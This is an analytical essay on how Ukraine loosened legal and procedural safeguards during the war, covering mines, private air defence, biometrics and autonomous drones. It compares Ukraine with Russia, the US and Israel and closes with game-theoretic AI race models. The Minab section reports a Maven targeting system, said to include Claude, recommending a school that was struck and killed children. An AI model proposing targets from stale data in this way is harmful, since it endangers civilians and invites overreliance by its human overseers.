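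Kolb finds only one ground for suspension in the Vienna Convention worth serious discussion, a fundamental change of circumstances. Russia can't have breached a treaty it never joined, and Ukraine can still comply, though doing so puts it at a disadvantage. A change of circumstances is at least arguable, because Ukraine may have accepted the ban on the assumption that it would never have to fight an invader who used mines. But no international tribunal has accepted that plea since the Vienna Convention came into force. The Ottawa Convention also forbids the use of mines "under any circumstances", and a ban on using a weapon would mean little if war were enough to lift it. Even if the plea were valid, Ukraine would have to consult the other parties first. Kolb concludes that the treaty still binds Ukraine, with some doubt about whether a change of circumstances could justify suspension.

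The other parties agreed that Ukraine is still bound. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* names Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia among the states that formally objected. The organisation, which clears mines in Ukraine, argues that accepting the suspension would have let any government set aside its obligations when civilians most needed them. It reports that civilians made up 90 percent of recorded casualties in 2024 and that almost half of them were children. Humanity & Inclusion's *Ukraine announces departure from Ottawa Treaty* (2025) adds that the mines are no longer effective. Several governments with competent armies evidently disagreed, and if the claim were true, Ukraine would have gained nothing by dropping the ban.

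Ukrainian law now treats the Ottawa Convention's ban on anti-personnel mines as suspended, although the other parties to the treaty deny that Ukraine had the power to suspend it. It is less clear how far Ukraine's practice has changed. In October 2025, the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* reported no information that Ukraine was using these mines. It also noted that no state had previously refused to meet its obligations under the treaty during an ongoing conflict.

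### The neighbours that left in peacetime

Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also decided to leave the convention in 2025. None of them was at war, so their withdrawals could take effect after six months. All five border Russia and fear being at a disadvantage if it attacks them.

The comparison makes it hard to say that only a state fighting for its life drops this safeguard. Five countries dropped it as a precaution before Ukraine acted, so a threat can weaken a legal limit long before it endangers a state's survival. States far from Russia did not follow them, so fear of Russia still looks like the main cause.

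The convention's wording may have encouraged them to leave. A clause meant to hold states to the ban when it mattered most prevents a government from leaving once it has been invaded. A government that merely suspects it will want mines therefore has a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

The timing fits poorly with the idea that legal limits simply weaken as danger grows. Ukraine kept the ban when Russian columns were approaching Kyiv and again during the shell shortage, then dropped it in the fourth year of the full-scale war. It had already waived tenders and state trials in 2022. The prediction that legal limits protecting other people would weaken first is therefore wrong about the order, at least on paper. This is partly because a treaty is harder to set aside than a trial procedure. By the summer of 2025, leaving was also less embarrassing because the neighbours had left. And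 Russia was turning from armoured columns to small groups of infantry, against which these mines are more useful, so keeping the ban may have put Ukraine at a greater military disadvantage than before.

The mine case also doesn't fit the idea that armies protect their own people. Ukraine would lay the mines on its own land, where they could kill Ukrainian farmers for decades. A government that accepts this is putting the present danger to its population ahead of a later one.

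### UN votes and voluntary promises

The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons each year from 2023 to 2025. Russia announced in the assembly's disarmament committee that it would vote against the first. The second passed by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024), and the third by 164 to six, with seven abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

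Small Wars Journal states that Ukraine has supported resolutions on the human role in the use of force, but this general statement doesn't show how Ukraine voted in each of these years. For a separate 2025 resolution on military AI in general, the United Nations lists the five states that voted against, including Russia and the United States, and the five that abstained. Ukraine is in neither group, so it either voted in favour or didn't vote.

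A vote in favour would be weak evidence of restraint anyway. The 2024 resolution created a forum for discussing autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots*, 2024), and the 2025 resolution urged the existing talks in Geneva to finish the elements of a possible agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). Neither would have grounded any Ukrainian drones. A binding treaty would be a real test of restraint. The ICRC (2026) wants one with clear prohibitions and warns that states are already loosening the limits on where they use such weapons and against what.

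According to The Cairo Review, Ukraine has also aligned itself with the voluntary 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which sets out principles such as human responsibility but has no means of enforcement. The defence ministry's rule requiring human approval goes further, at least on paper.

At home, the digital ministry published a roadmap for regulating AI in October 2023. It drew on the European Union's planned AI Act and covered mainly civilian and commercial uses. The Cairo Review notes that the roadmap doesn't explicitly regulate military AI, but treats its principles of transparency and human-centred design as a sign of national attitudes. That reading is generous, since principles for civilian software don't bind a drone unit. But the omission is also weak evidence of wartime recklessness, because the EU exempted systems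 used exclusively for military purposes from its own AI Act when it was not fighting for survival.

### Companies that shoot down drones

Ukraine has loosened its rules on who may fire weapons, as well as on which weapons may be used. Under an experimental programme, private companies can form air-defence groups to protect their premises from Russian drones. By June 2026, 43 businesses had applied and 30 had received authorisation. Nova Poshta, the country's largest express-delivery company, is taking part.

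On 4 November 2026 the defence ministry announced six changes, which UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Expands Private Air Defense to Manned Aircraft and Warhead-Equipped Interceptor Drones* lists:

- A company may protect another company's facilities under a contract.
- Companies may transfer air-defence equipment to one another if the Air Force Command approves.
- Firms in Defence City, a support scheme for arms manufacturers, may take part, as may firms that the ministry considers critically important.
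- Groups may use manned aircraft.
- Interceptor drones may carry warheads and electric detonators, under new regulations.
- The minimum age for team members falls from 21 to 18.

The main safeguard is that every group stays under military command and works within the national air-defence system. This matters most now that companies can fly manned aircraft, because an interceptor crew that doesn't know where its own side's planes are could kill a pilot. None of the six changes specifies how much software may do in an interception.

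Under the programme, the state gives up part of its control over armed force but replaces a ban with military command. Whether this protects people as well as the ban did depends on how closely officers supervise the groups. A team of 18-year-old employees handling explosive drones next to a warehouse needs more supervision than a team with nets and unarmed interceptors.

The employees also face a legal risk. The law of war protects civilians only while they take no direct part in hostilities, and shooting down an enemy's drones probably counts as taking part. Russia could also argue that a depot with its own air defence has become a military target. Ukrainian companies may reasonably reply that Russia attacks depots anyway.

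By June the groups had shot down just over 20 drones. In October Ukraine's forces shot down an average of that many drones and missiles every two hours, counting only those from mass attacks. The programme was small and new in June, and it may have grown since. But the figure suggests that the government widened it more for its potential, and to let businesses pay for some of their own protection, than for its results. Ukraine's position at the front had improved by then, but its cities were still under heavy attack, the danger this programme addresses.

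### Faces, bodies and battlefield footage

In 2022 Ukrainian officials began using Clearview AI, an American search engine for faces, to identify dead Russian soldiers. Ukraine also has to find its own missing. The government says its register of missing people lists more than 90,000, including soldiers, civilians and children. In September 2025 the cabinet approved a pilot project to identify bodies using biometric data, such as facial features or fingerprints. A 2023 order had already provided for collecting biological samples from soldiers and police officers.

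These measures reduce people's privacy for their own and their families' benefit, and the law of war encourages states to identify the dead. The main danger is a wrong match. If a face search wrongly matched one pair in 10,000, comparing one body with 90,000 photographs would produce nine false candidates on average. Officials would need DNA, documents or a relative's confirmation before telling a family that its son was dead. Searches for living suspects would produce false matches at the same rate, and The Cairo Review reports that investigators use facial recognition to trace people suspected of war crimes.

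A proposal for civilian surveillance is harder to justify by the needs of the war. Citing public safety, the interior ministry drafted a law for a national video network that would recognise faces in real time and store personal information for up to 15 years. Cameras would cover streets, schools, businesses and clinics, including those far from the fighting. The Cairo Review warns that such systems can outlast the war and be used to track journalists or dissidents. A time limit tied to the end of martial law would have helped show how much of the proposal was meant for the war.

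The defence ministry lets Ukrainian companies train models on battlefield video labelled by its Avengers team, a collection that Euromaidan Press put at five million frames. This should improve target recognition, which can spare civilians as well as help crews hit more tanks. But the frames may also show villagers, wounded men and the positions of Ukrainian crews. A platform can let a company train a model without downloading the video, and Ukraine has a strong military reason to insist on this, because Russia would learn from a leak what Ukrainian drones can see. Ukraine has much less reason to blur villagers' faces before engineers view the footage, and access controls designed to keep military secrets will protect the villagers' privacy only incidentally.

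### What allies asked for

Ukrainian officials openly link legal restraint to the supply of foreign weapons. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Delivery of humanitarian aid by drone and evacuation of civilians*, Inna Zavorotko, a lieutenant colonel in the ministry's legal department, described the 2024 voluntary report as a way to show partners that Ukraine follows the law of war and can be trusted with arms. Zavorotko also told the Ukrainian Red Cross that a reputation for keeping agreements is crucial for receiving military aid. As a lawyer, Zavorotko has some interest in saying this because it gives generals a reason to listen to legal advice, but the choice of argument also shows what Zavorotko expected to be persuasive.

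Cluster munitions are the best documented case of a condition becoming a rule. These weapons scatter small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and endanger civilians later. Ukraine never joined the treaty that bans them. When the United States announced on 7 July 2023 that it would supply them, a Pentagon official said that Ukraine had promised in writing not to use them in populated urban areas and to record where it used them. Three days later, the Ukrainian defence minister ordered the armed forces to use cluster munitions only away from populated areas, to register each use and mark it on a map, and to have the land cleared before anyone used it again, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine.

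The order added a restriction in the middle of the war, and the sequence of events makes foreign pressure the most likely reason. Following it could put Ukrainian forces at a disadvantage, for example when Russian infantry took cover in a village. But the army gained far more from the shells than it lost through the restriction, so accepting the condition was an easy choice. Some batteries may not have followed the order.

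Allies also wanted to know where their weapons went. Hanna Maliar, then a deputy defence minister, said Ukrainian and American specialists were building a system to monitor foreign weapons, on top of parliamentary and international controls, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ministry of Defense Ukraine implements weapons monitoring*. Such monitoring protects donors from diversion and theft, but it doesn't check whether a strike was lawful.

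Ukraine's dependence on its allies did not preserve the mine ban. Norway objected formally but kept giving Ukraine military aid, so the objection had no material consequence. The United States, Ukraine's most powerful supplier, never joined the convention and had agreed in November 2024 to supply anti-personnel mines, which the convention barred Ukraine from accepting.

The difference between the two cases suggests that allies restrain Ukraine much more when they attach a specific condition to something it wants than when they express regret. This limits their influence over AI, because Ukraine builds most of its attack drones itself, and a promise about American cluster shells applies only to those shells. Foreign governments that pay for Ukrainian drones could ask for a legal review or a test on civilian vehicles before sending the money.

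## Comparison with Russia and with states not fighting for survival

Ukraine loosened its testing rules, purchasing rules and mine ban while fighting for survival, but guidance software was also getting better and cheaper. Separating these causes requires comparing Ukraine with states that had similar technology but faced less of a threat. If those states kept safeguards that Ukraine dropped, the threat is the likely reason. If they dropped the same safeguards at the same time, something they all shared probably mattered more.

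Suppose Ukraine cut its drone testing from 12 months to one, while a country at peace cut its testing from 12 months to six. The comparison suggests that Ukraine would have reached six months even without the threat, so the threat would account for the other five. This estimate depends on how similar the two countries are, and no country closely resembles Ukraine. Countries also learn from each other. If an American official speeds up drone approvals after studying the war in Ukraine, the threat to Ukraine has indirectly affected American policy too, and the comparison would understate the threat's effect.

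Russia is a useful comparison because it fights on the same front, against similar jamming and with some of the same chips, but losing in Ukraine would not end the Russian state. Its leaders have called the war existential, and some of them may believe it. The United States faced no threat to its survival when it attacked Iran in 2026.

### Russian drones and Russian rules

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a student and two men. Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drone had picked its own target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their reasons. The drone was flying in a group of about six, which had cameras but no antennas and were not transmitting. They carried small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer from the Zaporizhzhia drone held pictures of the terrain and code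 for the kinds of object the drone was meant to attack.

The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering. But a drone flying to fixed coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either, so the case that a machine chose the target depends on the code, which only Ukrainian experts have described. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians.

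According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), a person sent the drone to that city petrol station, and its software was trained to look for propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and blew up. So the software only chose what to hit at the station. A rule requiring human approval would probably not have saved the three victims, since the person approving the strike could have been the one who picked the station.

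Russia has published little about the rules its own forces must follow when using AI, and Euromaidan Press notes that it has said less and less about military AI since 2022. In United Nations talks, Russia has long argued that the existing law of war is enough and that each state should decide how to keep humans in control. It may have stricter internal orders. But no Russian rule on human approval is known, so the Molniya isn't evidence that Russia has loosened one. Its use suggests only that a state will use such weapons even when its survival is not at stake.

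Russian forces have also done great harm to civilians with drones that people controlled. Human approval protects civilians only if the person approving wants to spare them. Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) cites Ukrainian officials who reported drone strikes on hospitals and industry in five cities, including Kharkiv and Kherson. In July 2025 Ukraine had to close stretches of a highway in Donetsk region to civilians because of Russian FPVs. Officials also struggled to get medical aid to three towns, mainly because of fibre-optic drones, whose pilots can see what they are about to hit.

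### What each side copied

The Russian and Ukrainian armies have often responded to each other's inventions within months. Jammers spread along the front in 2023, and in March 2024 Ukrainian units began the first large-scale use of AI-guided drones, but they had lost interest by June. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* attributes this to a company that sold cheap kits without training, so soldiers paid for guidance that didn't work.

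Russia began using drones guided by fibre-optic cable in mid-2024 to counter jamming. Ukraine's drone branch was flying its own cable drones by January 2025. The Institute for the Study of War found that Russian cable drones could reach about seven kilometres early that spring and about 20 by summer. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, said fibre optics "turned out to be far more effective than AI-based targeting". Competition with Russia helped preserve a safeguard in this case, because the technology Ukraine copied keeps the pilot in control until impact.

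Russia and Ukraine seem to have developed guidance software in parallel. By 2023 Russia's Lancet drone was using an Nvidia module to track targets, according to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024). AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) reports that in 2023 a founder of the Russian drone maker Albatros told Russia's defence ministry about talks on a guidance system for FPVs. Russian firms were therefore working towards guided FPVs before Ukraine used them in large numbers.

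Ukraine responded defensively to Russia's autonomous Molniya drone, which it says Russia began testing around Zaporizhzhia in May 2026. Ukrainian units first shot down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June, with interceptors made by General Cherry, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). On 3 July, Zakharchenko (2026) warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that conventional detectors might miss them. Many detectors work by picking up a drone's radio signals, and these drones emitted none. Ukraine needed better detection and more interceptors, neither of which requires letting a machine choose which people to attack.

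But Ukraine has also been testing a drone that picks its own targets without a radio link. Mykhailo Fedorov, the dismissed defence minister, told Kramer (2026) in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* that it had carried out strikes in occupied Crimea but was not in mass production. This is better evidence than the drone maker's story about ten drones near Chasiv Yar, because Fedorov had run the ministry until two weeks earlier. He may have had a reason to promote the weapon, since he named it among the technologies he might work on next. But the admission was also awkward for the government, whose official position, according to Small Wars Journal, is that it does not field such systems.

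Both statements could be true, because testing a weapon isn't the same as fielding it. Whether the tests broke the ministry's rule on human approval depends on which published version of the rule is right and on what the drones attacked, since an unmanned radar station is a very different target from a barracks. Fedorov gave no date for the tests, so they don't show whether one country copied the other or each had the idea independently.

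Ukraine and Russia seem to have mostly copied each other's technology rather than each other's relaxed safeguards. If one side were copying the other's relaxed safeguards, its officials would probably justify the change by pointing to what the enemy allows itself, as Ukraine did when it left the mine ban. On AI, Fedorov talked about saving soldiers' lives, and developers talk about jamming. Valerii Zaluzhnyi's warning that Ukraine must win the race by 2027 is closer to that kind of justification, but it concerns what Russian drones will be able to do, regardless of Russia's rules.

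### American rules without a threat to survival

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive this senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Ukraine's rule is therefore stricter on paper than that of the United States, which is not fighting for survival.

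By mid-2026 Americans were arguing over the directive's terms. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the push to put AI into weapons exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapon" means, and that the definitions need an update. The wording matters because systems outside the definition do not need the senior review.

American policy also moved towards speed. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo then set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In November Hegseth reissued guidance meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026,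 *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). About two weeks later, Ukraine simplified its approvals for drones and jammers.

Creating a new command doesn't by itself remove any check, and faster approval may cut only paperwork. But the two governments were moving in the same direction in the same month, and only one was fighting for its existence. This is evidence against attributing Ukraine's November reform to the threat alone.

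### The school in Minab

The most serious American failure came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, when two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and most of the dead were children.

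American forces were using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that combines intelligence and proposes targets. The system, which included Anthropic's Claude model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site.

The mistake had started years before. American intelligence had listed the site as military, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a system that had no connection to the main military intelligence database, as CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员* (2026), a Chinese state television summary of American reports, recounts. Accounts differ on why nobody caught the error afterwards:

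- People familiar with the first inquiry blamed a probable intelligence error on the target list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
- CNN's three sources said that officials ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own target-development platform.
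- Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.
- Bloomberg's sources also blamed staffing cuts, and Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter that relays the investigation, adds a gutted civilian-protection office.

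All four accounts could be true, but the second and third are hard to reconcile. If staff ignored the platform's warnings, they trusted the software too little on the one point that mattered, whereas if they expected a warning and saw none, they trusted it too much. The two accounts could both be true if the warnings appeared in one system while the people choosing targets were looking at another. Poor organisation would then be as much of a problem as automation bias.

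Lack of time is a poor excuse for not rechecking targets. If rechecking a target took two hours, 250 people could recheck 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. The United States also chose when to start the war, so it could have checked many fixed sites beforehand. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) regards the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and the UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

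It is still unknown who approved the strike, what that person saw on the screen, and whether an analyst without Maven would have made the same mistake. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* quotes an Associated Press investigation which noted that the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility five months after the strike. If Developments Today, an obscure site, is right in *A Strike That Changed the Debate*, the Pentagon nevertheless went on to require every service to adopt Maven by September.

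The school strike in Minab shows that a state can neglect checks on its targets even when its survival isn't in question. The haste that CNN's sources described came from wanting to hit a great many targets quickly. A Ukrainian drone developer who spoke to Livingstone (2026) for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* saw the strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

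### What Washington and Beijing promised

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China's account, as reported in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), mentioned keeping AI "always under human control" but did not specify what that would require of soldiers.

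The promise requires only that a human be involved, which is a very low standard. If Petraeus is right, a human was involved at Minab, so that strike would have complied. The promise would rule out a drone that nobody launches or directs, but perhaps not the Molniya at Zaporizhzhia, since a person sent it to the petrol station. It would have restricted either army so little that it is weak evidence that states not fighting for survival are more careful than Ukraine.

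### Israel

It is harder to say whether Israel was fighting for survival. Many Israelis saw the Hamas attack of October 2023 as a threat to their country's existence, while critics say Hamas never had the means to destroy a state with one of the strongest armies in the region. People who disagree about this will draw opposite conclusions from Lavender, the system that proposed people as targets in Gaza. If approving a target really took 20 seconds, the haste might have been because Israel felt threatened or because the software produced so many names.

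Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches an area for radars and destroys them without further orders, was the main weapon of its type in service until about 2015, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues note. Israel had therefore let a machine choose targets years before October 2023. But a radar can be detected by its transmissions and looks nothing like a civilian, so the Harpy gave up much less protection for civilians than a drone that hunts people would.

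### Who supplied the evidence

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and the reports by Meduza and The Insider on the deaths in Zaporizhzhia all summarise a single New York Times article. That article relied on Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in showing Russian weapons to be lawless. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed their computers, and Nvidia confirmed what the computers were. These checks support the claim about the hardware, but the crucial reading of the code comes only from the Ukrainian side.

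Russian coverage adds limited evidence. Lenta.ru's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026) reported a Molniya attack without a pilot, but its source was a Telegram post by Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, so it does not confirm the attack from the Russian side.

Manufacturers have a different bias. Viktor Sakharchuk, who blamed another company's cheap kits for the collapse of interest in AI guidance, runs a rival company, Twist Robotics. LB.ua's expert on the future of autonomous drones was the communications director of a firm that makes drone AI. Companies may also exaggerate their weapons' autonomy to generals and play it down to journalists. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that governments and manufacturers are often vague about how autonomous their weapons are and whether anyone has used the autonomous modes.

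Secrecy also distorts the comparison between countries. US journalists found a dozen people willing to talk about Minab, while a similar Russian mistake might never become public. The number of known incidents is therefore a poor measure of how cautious each state is.

### Five explanations for loosening

The main alternatives to the threat to survival as an explanation are maturing technology, falling cost, a lack of soldiers and domestic politics. Ukraine had all five factors at once, while the other countries had only some of them.

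| State | Threat to survival | Short of soldiers | What it loosened or neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Yes | Yes | Tenders, state trials, the mine ban, probably human approval in some tests |
| Russia | No, though its leaders claim one | Increasingly | Possibly human approval, if it ever required it |
| United States | No | No | Checks on targets in Iran, and possibly weapons approvals |
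| Finland, Poland and the Baltic states | Feared one, but were at peace | Not at war | The mine ban |

The threat explains Ukraine's first weeks best, because new software could not have been the reason Ukraine waived competitive tenders. It also explains the mine ban fairly well, if fear of a future attack counts as a threat.

The timing of Ukraine's use of AI guidance fits improvements in the technology much better than it fits the danger the country faced. In the spring of 2024 Ukraine was just emerging from its worst shortage of shells, and its units should have been desperate for anything that might work. They tried AI guidance but gave it up within about three months because it kept failing. Two years later Ukraine's military position had improved, but the software was also better, and both Ukraine and Russia were testing drones that chose their own targets.

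Price helps explain why autonomy spread to ordinary drones. In the 1980s, Tomahawk missiles were already matching camera images to stored pictures of the terrain, but an army could hardly put their electronics into a $400 drone. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, estimated that simple AI targeting adds about $150 to the price of a drone. A $400 drone with this targeting costs less per hit if its success rate rises from 15 percent to at least 21 percent. Any army would find that attractive, however much danger it faced. But low cost can't explain Minab, because Maven was a large and expensive system.

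A shortage of soldiers clearly made Ukraine more eager to use machines. One pilot can control at most about five drones, according to Euromaidan Press, while software might one day control hundreds. Russia has far more people to call up and was testing the same kind of drone at about the same time, so the shortage was probably not decisive. At Minab, too few people may have been checking targets, but if so, the Pentagon had chosen to cut the staff.

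Domestic politics can push in the same direction, since voters like weapons that keep soldiers away from the front. In a July 2026 Rating Group poll, 72 percent of Ukrainians opposed Fedorov's dismissal. Fedorov said he had raised the share of weapons spending that went to drones and other technology from 60 to 90 percent. Under his successor, the ministry held its strike trials in September and the government simplified approvals again in November. This suggests that the policy did not depend on one ambitious minister, though it may have depended on the public that admired him.

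## How race models predict that competition lowers safety

The United States neglected checks on its targets in Iran without facing a threat to its survival, so the pressure on safeguards must sometimes come from elsewhere. Race models are mathematical models in which that pressure comes from competition, as rivals choose how much safety to give up in order to be first. Most of them describe a contest to build an AI system so powerful that its first owner gains a lasting advantage, which is very different from a contest between drone factories. But they can be used to calculate separately how much danger comes from the harm of losing, from having a close rival, and from what a competitor gives up by keeping the safeguard.

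### Two teams and one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known race model. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level alone.

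The payoffs are:

- 1 for a team that builds a working AI.
- 0 for everyone if there is a disaster.
- 1 − *e* for a team whose rival builds a working AI.

Enmity, written *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's victory. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. A state fighting for its survival has enmity close to 1, because a disaster caused by the technology would be little worse for it than losing.

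Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, and both know this. If the stronger team wins with safety *s*, the weaker one gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. The weaker team could win by cutting its own safety far enough, but it won't go below (1 − *e*) × *s*, because victory would then be worth less than defeat. The stronger team therefore takes as much safety as it can while still matching the score its rival would reach at that point:

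0.7 − *s* = 0.5 − (1 − *e*) × *s*, so *s* = 0.2/*e*

In general, the winner's safety is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger team's safety | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weaker team's safety | 0.6 | 0 |
| Score of each team | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of disaster | 20% | 80% |
| Stronger team's payoff | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Weaker team's payoff | 0.6 | 0 |

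The stronger team wins these ties. In both columns the teams are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice. If the stronger team in the right-hand column raised its safety to 0.3, its rival would win with no precautions and disaster would be certain. The stronger team wins at either level of enmity, so the extra corner-cutting only raises the chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the race would be completely safe.

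### Knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk before anyone draws a capability, under different assumptions about what the teams will know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 1, enmity 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| *µ* = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
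| *µ* = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The danger is never greatest when teams know nothing about their positions in the race. Such a team can't tell whether lowering its safety level *s* would change who wins. If it lowers *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *e* × *s* more to it than losing. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk without gaining anything. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*), which is 0.5 for two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) with *µ* at 1.

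Some teams have a reason to gamble once they know more about capabilities. The danger comes from close rivals when capabilities are public, and from teams that know they are weak when each team knows only its own capability. Which situation is worse depends on enmity and on *µ*, so the model doesn't support the simple conclusion that secrecy makes a race safer. A larger *µ* always reduces the risk, because skill then matters more and cutting corners matters less.

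More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With *µ* and enmity both at 1 and no information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent. But more teams can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because a weak team is much less likely to come first out of five.

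### Laggards who gamble

Real states can wait, learn and change their minds. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models this with two states that choose in each round whether to wait or to deploy a technology they don't fully understand. Over time they may learn how to deploy it more safely. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. Each side's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −*e* if it loses and 0 if it wins.

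In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a neck-and-neck race is the most dangerous kind when everyone knows both sides' capabilities. Stafford and colleagues find that the effect of closing the gap depends on the laggard. If the laggard doesn't much mind losing, or its technology is too primitive to win with, it waits, and the danger rises only if it catches up. But a laggard that dreads defeat and has a technology with a fair chance of success will deploy it early. Catching up would make this laggard safer, because it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. The leader may also take more risk, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

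*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this prediction some support from human players. Participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. People playing a simplified game risk much less than governments do, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

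Stafford and colleagues also show how safety research can increase the risk of disaster. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, neither side uses it. If engineers reduce that chance to 16 percent, both sides deploy it at every stage, and the overall risk rises. Further improvements reduce the risk because both sides are already deploying it at every stage. Stafford and colleagues warn that partial progress could likewise lead governments to field AI weapons while substantial risks remain.

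### Luck and secrecy

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. If two states' scores differ by *d*, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)), where *m* is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 88 percent when it is 10 and 98 percent when it is 20.

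Decisive races, in which a small lead settles the outcome, are usually more dangerous than races decided mostly by luck. When luck dominates, a state gains very little by cutting corners, so it has little reason to do so. Luck also changes how information affects safety. In one example with high enmity, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. The earlier warning about too much information therefore applies mainly to decisive races.

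Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States then spent heavily and continued in secret, despite Edward Teller's fear that a test could ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941. Enmity and decisiveness rose together, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

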